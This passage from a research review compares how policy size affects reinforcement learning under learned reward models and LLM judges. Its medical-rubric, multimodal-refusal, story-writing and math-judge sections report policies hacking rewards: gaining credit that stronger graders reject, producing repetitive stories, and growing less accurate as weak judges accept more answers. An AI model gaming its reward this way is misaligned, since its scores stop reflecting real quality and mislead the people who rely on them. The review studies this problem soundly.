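The remaining explanation is that SFT has already given the larger policy most of the benefit. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may imitate human demonstrations more accurately, which would raise its starting score without helping it learn from the reward. A relevant POLAR experiment used the same reference answers as examples for SFT instead of as a guide for the reward. SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's average by 0.3 points and raised the 32-billion-parameter policy's by 1.3.

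On general tasks, the larger policy gained 8.3 points from SFT, more than half of the 14.9 it gained from reinforcement learning, while the smaller policy gained nothing from SFT. Larger policies seem to learn more from good examples. But across all 20 benchmarks, the larger policy gained less than a quarter as much from SFT as from reinforcement learning, so this can explain only part of the pattern.

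### Rubrics, judges and stories

Many developers now use a general language model as a judge instead of training a reward model on human preferences. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a judge checked answers to medical questions against a list of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a panel of three stronger models re-mark the answers.

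All three policies reached similar scores from the weak judge, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel. At every size, the panel unanimously rejected about 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited early in training, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. This similarity across sizes agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size had little effect on exploitation. However, in an earlier result summarized in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods that learn directly from preferences.

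*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found less exploitation in larger models, although its rewards were mostly simple rules instead of learned models. Policies were trained to answer or refuse questions about images, under a reward that favoured refusals. The share of answers that a stronger model classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion, but the largest policy's answers were still worse than its own SFT version's in 54.9% of comparisons. A better reward, which also checked for keywords from a reference answer, improved the average score at every size, but the gains showed no trend with size. They were 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 on a ten-point scale, from the smallest policy to the largest.

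Larger policies have a clearer lead in creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using online DPO, in which a judge repeatedly picks the better of two new stories from the policy. A separate 32-billion-parameter model rated the results on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered without written reasoning, larger policies reached higher ratings. Averaged over each run's five best checkpoints, the 8-billion policy's rating was 178 points above the 4-billion policy's, which corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of about 74%.

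When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, the 8-billion-parameter policy still peaked highest, but it did so at around step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may find this judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues caution that the curves do not show why the peaks differ.

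These ratings compare how good the policies were, not how much each improved from its starting point. A policy can also get a high rating despite obvious faults. With the judge that did not reason in writing, 94% of the stories the 4-billion-parameter policy wrote at its peak opened with the same line.

### The same policies with a judge and with the true answers

The most direct way to isolate the effect of a learned reward is to train the same policies on the same tasks with and without it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this with GRPO on school mathematics, using Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judges that provided the learned reward were given each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The policies started at 33% and 61% accuracy on unseen problems, and the table shows how much this changed after 150 steps.

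| Source of the reward | 0.5 billion (points) | 1.5 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion | −24 | −18 |
| Llama 3.2 judge, 3 billion | −22 | −17 |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | −8 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | +2.2 | +5.4 |

When the reward was based on the correct answers, the larger policy gained more, although the 95% intervals overlap (−1.5 to 5.9 points for the smaller policy and 1.3 to 9.6 for the larger). With the best judge, neither policy improved. With the weaker judges, both policies got worse while the judges accepted more of their answers. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% afterwards. Even the best judge accepted a fluent solution that wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

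The larger policy lost fewer points under the three weaker judges, so size may partly protect against a bad reward. But the larger policy still did not learn mathematics from a judge that could not reliably distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

When the reward is a learned model, larger policies usually finish with higher scores, but they do not reliably gain more from training. The general claim that larger models respond better to reinforcement learning is therefore only partly supported. Larger policies often do gain more when a program checks the answers, and which size gains most can depend on whether one counts points or errors. In the POLAR experiments, the 32-billion-parameter policy's gain ranged from −0.2 to 6.0 points depending on the reward model, while changing the policy's size under the same reward model changed the gain by at most 1.4 points.
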